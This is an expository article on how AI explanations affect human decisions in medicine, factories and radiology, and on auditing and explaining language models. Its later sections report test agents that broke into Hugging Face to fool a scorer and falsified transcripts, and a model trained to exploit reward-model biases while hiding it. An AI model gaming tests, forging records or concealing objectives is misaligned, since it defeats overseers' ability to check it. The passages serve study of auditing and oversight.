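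The paper concludes that it would be better to give explanations only to the less accurate half of students, with a gain of 4.7 points compared with 3.3 for giving everyone explanations. But 4.7 seems to be the average gain among only the students who would still receive them. The other half would gain nothing, so the average over all students would be about 2.4, which is worse than giving everyone explanations. Accurate and confident students, for example, would lose the net 2.3 points they gained from explanations. Withholding explanations only from accurate but unsure students might work slightly better than giving them to everyone, if a hospital could identify those students.

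A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested whether doctors respond as students do. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged images of skin conditions with the help of an AI, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered the accuracy of lay participants by 14.6% when they saw only the AI's answer and by 21.1% when a language model also explained it. Correct advice with an explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the correct answer alone did.

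The physicians resisted wrong explanations much better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7% when an explanation was added. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* therefore describes them as performing best without an explanation, but Digital Health Insights notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians' confidence did become a better guide to whether they were right, which is useful if they rely on it to decide when to get a second opinion. The students' confidence became a worse guide, since they grew more certain even when the AI misled them.

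HospiMedica reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment. The medical students always committed to an answer first, so explanations might have affected them more in a system that shows its advice immediately.

### Judging the age of a foetus

The skin study averaged over many people, but a hospital also needs to know how much its clinicians differ. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined this with ten UK clinicians, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. The clinicians estimated how far along a pregnancy was from ultrasound images of the foetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

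Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked without the AI in the first stage, saw its estimate in the second, and saw its estimate with an explanation in the third. The AI compared parts of the scan with parts of images from its training data, and its explanation used heatmaps to show these "this looks like that" matches. For example, it might estimate that a foetus was about 30 weeks old because part of its head resembled that of a 30-week foetus.

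On average, the clinicians' estimates were wrong by 23.5 days in the first stage, 15.7 in the second and 14.3 in the third. The AI's estimate clearly helped, but the further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues also report each clinician's change between the last two stages, which ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. An analysis of those ten changes gives a 95% confidence interval for the average effect of roughly 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

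Four of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations, though two of them were worse by only 0.4 and 1.2 days. Changes that small may be due to chance. Two clinicians gave estimates within the AI's suggested range for every image in both stages, and even their average errors changed, by about half a day for one and a day for the other.

The larger changes were easier to interpret. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. They said that seeing where the model was looking made them trust it more. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The explanations had made this clinician "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and the clinician stopped revealing its predictions.

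Both results make sense because the AI was much better at this task than the clinicians. Its average error was 9.4 days, so anyone who copied it would have beaten the group average in every stage. An explanation could therefore improve someone's estimates just by making them copy more often, without helping them recognise a bad prediction. With a less accurate AI, the clinician who lost interest might have been the one who improved.

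Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far each clinician's estimate moved towards the AI's. A clinician who changed an estimate from 20 weeks to 22 after seeing the AI's estimate of 24 scored 0.5 for moving halfway. The average score was 0.65 with the AI's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant. Appropriate reliance, defined as moving towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth and not doing so when it was further away, was also similar (65.8% and 69.2%).

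Trust ratings didn't change significantly either, and they leaned slightly towards distrust. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates did rise, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. This increase was statistically significant but tiny, and it may have come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. Because of this fixed order, the study also can't establish that explanations caused the individual changes in performance.

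Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who later rated the explanations as helpful did tend to be the ones whose estimates had improved. A hospital could therefore let staff try an explanation system and keep it only if they find it useful, but a study of ten people is weak evidence for such a policy. Relying on staff opinions alone would also be risky, because the lay participants in the skin study found explanations convincing even when the AI was wrong.

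### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In all of these experiments, researchers already knew the right answer and no patient was waiting for treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a trial of an AI in live care at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

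The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the AI and left 51 without it. Each officer stayed in the same group for the whole trial, because someone who used the AI for one patient might remember its advice when treating the next without it. As an officer filled in a patient's electronic record, GPT-4o checked the entries and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with written guidance, which the officer could follow or ignore.

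The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients to check on them, and a panel of doctors judged the reported events without knowing which group the officer was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics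 have sicker patients, the difference between the raw percentages is partly due to differences between clinics.

The adjusted estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It found no sign that the AI was unsafe, though rare harms would also have been hard to detect. A large benefit therefore seems unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

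### Better notes and better health

The AI did improve what officers wrote down. The panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the AI. These are process measures, which describe the care a patient received, and improving them doesn't always lead to better patient outcomes, such as fewer treatment failures.

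Many patients in primary care recover even if the treatment plan is poor, and others stay ill despite a good one. Suppose an AI improves the plans of 100 patients in every 1,000, but only 5 of those 100 would otherwise have had a treatment failure. Even if every improved plan worked perfectly, there would be only 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial could therefore be large enough to detect the improvement in plans but too small to detect the health benefit.

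The notes may also have improved more than the care. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the patient's record, so a more complete record does not prove that the officer examined the patient more thoroughly. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant improvement in antibiotic use for fever, or in diagnosing and treating high blood pressure. They did find that antibiotic costs fell by about $0.15 per patient, compared with an average of $0.04 to run the language model, so at least some decisions seem to have changed.

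Researchers testing explanations would have to be especially careful when using clinical notes to measure the quality of clinicians' reasoning. An explanation provides reasons for a decision that the clinician can paste into the record. The notes would then look better reasoned even if the clinician had not thought about the case any differently.

### What the Kenyan trial left open

The Kenyan trial compared AI assistance with no AI assistance, so it did not measure how much explanations added to the benefit of that assistance. Any reasons in the AI's written guidance might have helped officers accept good advice, or officers might have responded only to the red signal and the recommendation.

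The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow the rest. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The main problem was apparently that officers neglected good advice, which suggests where an explanation could help.

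More persuasive explanations might help with that, even if they work as they did on the medical students, because most of the alerts were sound. But they could also persuade officers to follow the few dangerous alerts, and a single serious error might outweigh many small improvements. The student experiment can't show whether the explanations would do more good than harm in a busy clinic, where an officer may have no time to read a paragraph of reasons.

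None of the clinical studies above compared the same advice with and without an explanation in live care. The student, skin and ultrasound experiments varied the explanation but used recorded cases, while the Kenyan trial had real patients but varied only access to the AI.

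## Explanations of language models

Khanna and colleagues measured how GPT-4o's written reasons affected medical students, but their experiment couldn't show whether GPT-4o had picked a drug for those reasons. That is harder to establish for a language model than for a credit model. A bank can change one named input, such as card debt, and rerun its credit model, but a language model turns text into a huge set of unlabeled intermediate numbers.

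Researchers have tried to label those numbers, and auditors have looked for objectives that a model picked up in training. Others have tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its next one. In August 2026, investigators relied on models' written reasoning to work out why a group of AI agents had attacked a company.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. Researchers used to find out what a neuron responds to by reading the passages that activated it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave this job to GPT-4, which described all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The Decoder outlines three steps:

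1. GPT-4 received passages marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
2. Working from the description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on a set of passages.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The correlation between them was the description's score, where 1 is a perfect match.

In the second step, a language model does the forward simulation in place of the participant. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, most descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than people's. But over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which was supposed to mean that the description covered most of what strongly activated the neuron.

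Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions. They used GPT-3.5 to write sentences that fitted each description, then searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the description. One neuron, described as activating on days of the week, activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. It also activated on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

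A description with errors like these can still get a high score, because the score came from only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it most and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001", the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the wrong description gets a perfect score about 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues would catch the mistake, because about half of their test sentences would contain "2001".

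Their test was also stricter than the original claim, because it counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only to have described the strongest activations. A description of a neuron's main response could therefore fail the test and still be useful. The descriptions did contain some information, since they predicted activations much better than descriptions assigned to neurons at random.

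Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron does not explain what effect the neuron has. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences. It might also have no effect on the output, in which case the description would correctly state a correlation but would not help explain the model's behaviour.

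Huang and colleagues swapped activations between sentences to test whether neurons cause the behaviour attributed to them. For example, a model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers can rerun that sentence but give the supposed year neurons the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The tasks they actually tested included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities.

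Selecting neurons by the scores of their descriptions changed the model's answers about as often as selecting them at random, except for number neurons, where it did somewhat better. Selecting the neurons whose activations most closely tracked the relevant words was simpler and worked much better than either. In the model's first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Some neurons did matter, then, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them. There were hundreds of these neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This suggests that single neurons were the wrong thing to describe.

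Later work has mostly moved to features, which are patterns of activity spread across many neurons. A tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automated description to these features and added a score based on how altering a feature changes the model's output. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the cheaper of two language models, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Now that descriptions can be produced cheaply in bulk, the main difficulty is checking which ones are accurate.

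### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Developers usually have broader questions than what one feature does, such as whether training has given the model an unintended objective. An auditor can investigate and report a suspicion, but with an ordinary model there is no known correct answer to check the report against.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a language model so that explanations of its behavior could be checked against a known answer. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's replies, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 specific biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit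 most of those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of exploiting the reward model's flaws, and not only the specific habits it was trained on.

Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them had the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that define it. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The fourth team did not find the objective, but the other three all did. Their methods included searching the training data, using sparse autoencoders to see which features were active during strange replies, and writing prompts designed to draw out what the model normally concealed.

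Because the researchers knew the answer, they could count successes and failures, which is impossible in an ordinary audit. They could use the same set-up to measure how much a tool helps, by giving sparse autoencoders to half the teams and keeping everything else the same, but they would need more than four teams. The result fits the idea that access to weights and data matters, but the fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

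Success here may not carry over to problems that nobody planted. The training data contained documents about the biases, so a team that searched for the right words could find much of the objective written down. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Participants in a game like this also have good reason to expect that there is something to find, and will keep looking after an ordinary auditor would have stopped.

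The game also had no ordinary model, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose auditors report a hidden objective in 90% of the models that have one and in 10% of those that don't. If one model in 100 has a hidden objective, 1,000 audits would produce 9 correct reports and 99 false ones. As in fraud review, precision is lower because hidden objectives are rare.

Audits of released models provide limited evidence of how auditing works when nobody has planted a problem to find. Developers report these audits in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes an early version that sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in fictional scenarios from one of Anthropic's own experiments. The company traced this behaviour to transcripts of the experiment in the training data. Searching the training data can therefore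 also find the cause of an accidental problem, at least when that cause is a text someone can recognise.

In another audit, described in Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2025 system card, researchers looked for internal representations associated with recognising that a scenario was an artificial test. When they suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is better evidence than a description alone, because changing the representations also changed the model's behaviour. It also means that good behaviour under test may partly depend on the model recognising the test. Neither audit can show how many other problems it missed.

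### Predicting a model's answers from its own reasons

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Anthropic conceded in its Sonnet 4.5 system card that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Earlier tests often slipped a misleading hint into a question and checked whether the model disclosed using it. Newer models are misled by such hints less often, so these tests have fewer cases to check.

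An alternative is to ask the model what change to the question would reverse its answer, then make that change and check whether the answer reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test, which is the loan counterfactual applied to text. It also measures the size of the edit, because a model could pass too easily by rewriting the whole question.

Mayne and colleagues took a different approach, on the principle that a faithful explanation of one answer should help an observer predict the answers to similar questions. A language model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two details and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *B* its accuracy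 with it, the measure is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 79% scores 0.3, because the explanation removed 9 of the 30 points of error.

Explanations raised predictive accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five other language models made the predictions, and no people took part.

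Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this variation and not treat a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues checked how much the variation mattered for two models. A perfect predictor could have achieved 78% of the possible improvement for one and 91% for the other, but the actual figure was about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

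In the most revealing comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's computation. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement and the substitutes achieved 31.7%. The gap was statistically clear, at between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that an outsider could have supplied.

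Even the small advantage can be explained without introspection. A model that treats age as important in heart disease will tend to use age when it answers and mention age when it explains. The explanation would then match the answer because both drew on the same association, even if the model had no record of how it reached the answer. Such explanations may be good enough for predicting ordinary cases, but they would be less reassuring if the model had an incentive to hide something.

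Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

### What changed when people made the predictions

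Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on people. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. They then made predictions after also seeing GPT-4's explanation. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
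|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations helped people, but their evidence is weak. Each percentage for a type of question is based on 100 predictions, so the overall gain is about 15 extra correct answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance. On questions with a reversed assumption, people did worse than random guessing, with or without the explanation.

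Confidence changed much more, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanation always came second, as in the ultrasound study, so some of that increase may reflect practice. The study had no placebo to separate the effect of practice from that of the explanation. Still, the pattern resembles the fraud and clinical results.

The volunteers' notes suggest why the gain was so small. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. After reading that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheaper meals to eligible students, one volunteer could work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

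Explanations improved language models' predictions far more than people's. They raised average accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from Hong and Roth's scoring, since the models could apparently decline to predict, and explanations may have made them answer more often. On the cases that people also judged, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about half for random answers. A developer who tested explanations only on language models would have badly overestimated their value to people, and the same caution applies to the positive results of Mayne and colleagues.

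### Reasoning records after the Hugging Face attack

All of these tests used questions that gave a model little reason to mislead anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, meaning language models that work on long tasks by running commands, and they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators could learn from the agents' reasoning, and how hard it was to check.

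The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to post messages to each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text it wrote while working on the task.

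The main conclusion about motive was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had no such check, and an agent that submitted its calculated flag would have passed. A reader with only a record of the commands would have seen the break-in, but would have struggled to guess that the agents were trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

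Evidence outside the chains of thought also supports this conclusion. The agents could already produce every flag, so they had little need to steal answers, and they spent days building tools to fake their transcripts. They also discussed the scorer in messages to each other. Because these separate records agree with the chains of thought, the chains of thought are less likely to give a false account.

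METR also tested whether the records were complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. On their first two visits, when they had a smaller set of transcripts, they had mistaken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned from the fuller set that it was the name of an agent that had been organising much of the work.

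The trace shows that few messages were missing, but not that the reasoning was honest. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that an agent had falsified. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but its search missed some, and a more skilful forgery would be designed to be harder to find.

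The agents didn't seem to try to falsify their chains of thought, even though these would have given them away to any reader. METR isn't sure why. One possibility is that the agents never learned to adjust their reasoning for a scorer, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because of how OpenAI trained these models, and investigators can't assume that other models' reasoning is as informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning is a less dependable guide to what it is doing.

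Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out passages for people to check. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking label. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

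Outsiders can check even less, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the chains of thought. The investigators paraphrased others. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report says so.

The investigation had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the chains of thought helped beyond the messages and commands. A staged incident with a known cause could measure this. One group of investigators would receive only the messages and commands, another would also receive the chains of thought, and the researchers would count how often each group identified the right cause. Some of the staged agents should write misleading reasons, so that the researchers can see whether the second group notices.

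## Heatmaps in factories and radiology, and how to test across domains

Most of the experiments so far tested explanations in a single line of work, so a company in another industry has to guess whether the results apply to it. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same experiment in a factory and in radiology, and heatmaps improved the main outcome in both.

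### The same test in two trades

The factory experiment took place in 2021 at a Siemens site in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, each approved or rejected 200 circuit boards from photographs. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective. Workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the suspected defect was.

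In 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States did a similar task online. Each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven. The score and heatmap worked the same way.

The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of faulty images that people caught and the percentage of good images that they passed. As in fraud review, someone who approved everything would have a misleadingly high plain accuracy, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

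| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | +7.7 (3.3 to 12.0) |
| Factory: defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | +11.0 (3.6 to 18.4) |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | +4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) |
| Radiology: lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.4) |

Senoner and colleagues also report that the median error rate in the factory fell fivefold. The average error rate, taken as 100% minus balanced accuracy, fell only about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%. Heatmaps did not slow decisions, which took about 5 seconds in the factory and 10 to 11 seconds in radiology with or without them.

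Both groups saw the same scores, so these differences measure what the heatmaps added. The fraud and ultrasound experiments also tested professionals but found no significant benefit. Senoner and colleagues call the factory study a field experiment, but it was a test on recorded cases, because the workers judged stored photographs in a session arranged for the study.

### Where the gain came from

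The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was correct on 195 of the 200 boards and 45 of the 50 X-rays, so each experiment contained only five AI mistakes.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory: overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiology: followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
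| Radiology: overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the average factory worker made about ten more correct decisions per 200 boards than without them. Catching AI mistakes accounted for only half a decision of that gain, and the rest came from overruling the AI less often when it was right. The average radiologist made about four more correct decisions per 50 X-rays with heatmaps, but caught slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes.

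Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps help people recognise wrong predictions. In the factory, the difference was statistically significant, but that test only allows for variation between workers. Everyone saw the same five mistakes, so the result suggests that other workers would also catch those five, but it is much weaker evidence that workers would catch other mistakes the AI makes.

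In radiology, the entire improvement came from a drop in false alarms, from about 32% of healthy X-rays to 23%. A hospital that wants to avoid unnecessary follow-up scans would value that, but the result is no evidence that the heatmaps helped catch more lesions.

### When the highlight or the advice is wrong

Five mistakes are too few to study errors closely. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, avoided this problem by simulating the AI, which let them control when and how it failed. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool looked for a faulty bar among the 81 in a picture of a chocolate mould. The simulated AI labelled the mould as faulty or okay. In half of the AI-assisted trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one.

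The table gives error rates from the harder experiment, in which every fault was a small fracture.

| What the AI did | Share of moulds | Errors, verdict only | Errors, verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault and boxed it | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault but boxed an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault (no box) | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly reported no fault (no box) | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
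| Reported a fault that did not exist and boxed an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Across all trials, boxes roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. But if each of the five situations counts equally, the average error rate is almost the same without boxes (23.5%) as with them (23.2%). The easier experiment, which used six types of fault, had the same pattern with smaller effects. Correct boxes cut errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced ones raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%.

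When the box was misplaced, the AI's verdict was still right, so anyone who trusted it blindly would have answered correctly. Eye tracking helps explain why so many didn't. With a misplaced box, participants in the harder experiment spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. They seem to have checked the box, found nothing, and concluded that the AI was wrong. This shortcut worked well when there was no fault, as participants answered a second faster and made no more errors.

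Mammography readers made a different mistake by accepting bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations under three conditions, at least a month apart. They worked first unaided, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

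When the advice came before the radiologists' own decision, they followed the altered, incorrect recommendations in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When it came after an initial reading, it led them to abandon a correct answer in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Heatmaps appeared to halve how often wrong advice misled the radiologists, whereas in the X-ray experiment they had, if anything, made this slightly more common.

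The mammography result warrants caution. Readers always used the heatmaps last, when they had the most practice with the AI and had perhaps begun to recognise cases. The article also mentions changes only to the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original reading, they would sometimes have clashed with the altered advice, which could have warned readers. In a real error, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same mistaken calculation. The article gives accuracy on the unaltered cases for unaided reading (86.2%) and for AI with heatmaps (90.1%), but not for AI without heatmaps, so it does not show how much the heatmaps added when the advice was right.

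Heatmaps probably offer the least protection when the AI misses something, because there may be nothing to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that an AI had missed. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. The test set had only 14 such cases, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The experiment compared reading with and without AI, so it can't show what adding a heatmap would have done.

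### Which differences could explain the results

| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays | Chocolate (harder version) | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 factory workers | 113 radiologists | 30 volunteers | 6 breast radiologists |
| Images with a fault or disease | 14% | 14% | 67% | 50% |
| AI verdict correct | 97.5% | 90% | 80% | About 70% at most |
| Comparison | Separate random groups | Separate random groups | Same people, order balanced | Same people, heatmaps last |
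| Effect of highlights | Balanced accuracy up 7.7 points | Balanced accuracy up 4.7 points | Errors down 11.8 points | Wrong advice followed half as often |

(Müller and colleagues give their AI's accuracy as 70%, because they count a correct verdict with a misplaced box as an error.)

The factory and X-ray results differ by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. Chance could easily have produced this difference, so it may not need an explanation.

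If the difference is real, an obvious possible explanation is how much more accurate the AI was than the people using it. When they saw only the AI's score, factory workers were 7.0 points behind the AI in balanced accuracy and radiologists 3.1 points. The workers therefore had more to gain from anything that persuaded them to follow the AI.

Ease of checking may also explain the difference between the factory and radiology results. A missing component is obvious once someone points to it, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may still be hard to interpret. Without heatmaps, factory workers overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct outputs, and heatmaps removed nearly four-fifths of those errors. Radiologists overruled 27.6% without heatmaps, and heatmaps removed only about a third of those errors. Müller and colleagues draw a similar distinction between finding a fault and deciding whether something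 is a fault. They think false alarms did little damage in their study because an intact chocolate bar was easy to recognise. An eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, fits this account. When the AI was wrong, participants with explanations designed for checking looked back and forth between the AI's output and the X-ray more often.

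Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for circuit boards. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7), close to the effect on experienced staff. According to the preprint, both groups of factory workers also saw a reference image of a faultless board. If the online workers had one too, they could have checked a marked spot without much knowledge of electronics. In the mammography study, the least experienced readers benefited most, but there were only two of them.

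The comparison between the two experiments also depends on the outcome measured. Heatmaps had a large effect on faults caught in the factory but none in radiology, and they had opposite effects in the two settings on how often people overruled the AI's mistakes. The results were similar only for balanced accuracy.

### Four kinds of transfer

Senoner and colleagues argue that their results generalise because they found a benefit in two settings, although elsewhere they limit the claim to other visual inspection tasks. "Generalise" could mean at least four things here, and a result might transfer in one way but not another.

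Transfer to new data means the same people do the same job on different cases. The Siemens workers might get boards from a new supplier, photographs taken under different lighting, or scores from a retrained model. Testing this requires many images and, above all, many AI mistakes. The factory experiment collected 9,600 assessments, but all were of the same 200 boards.

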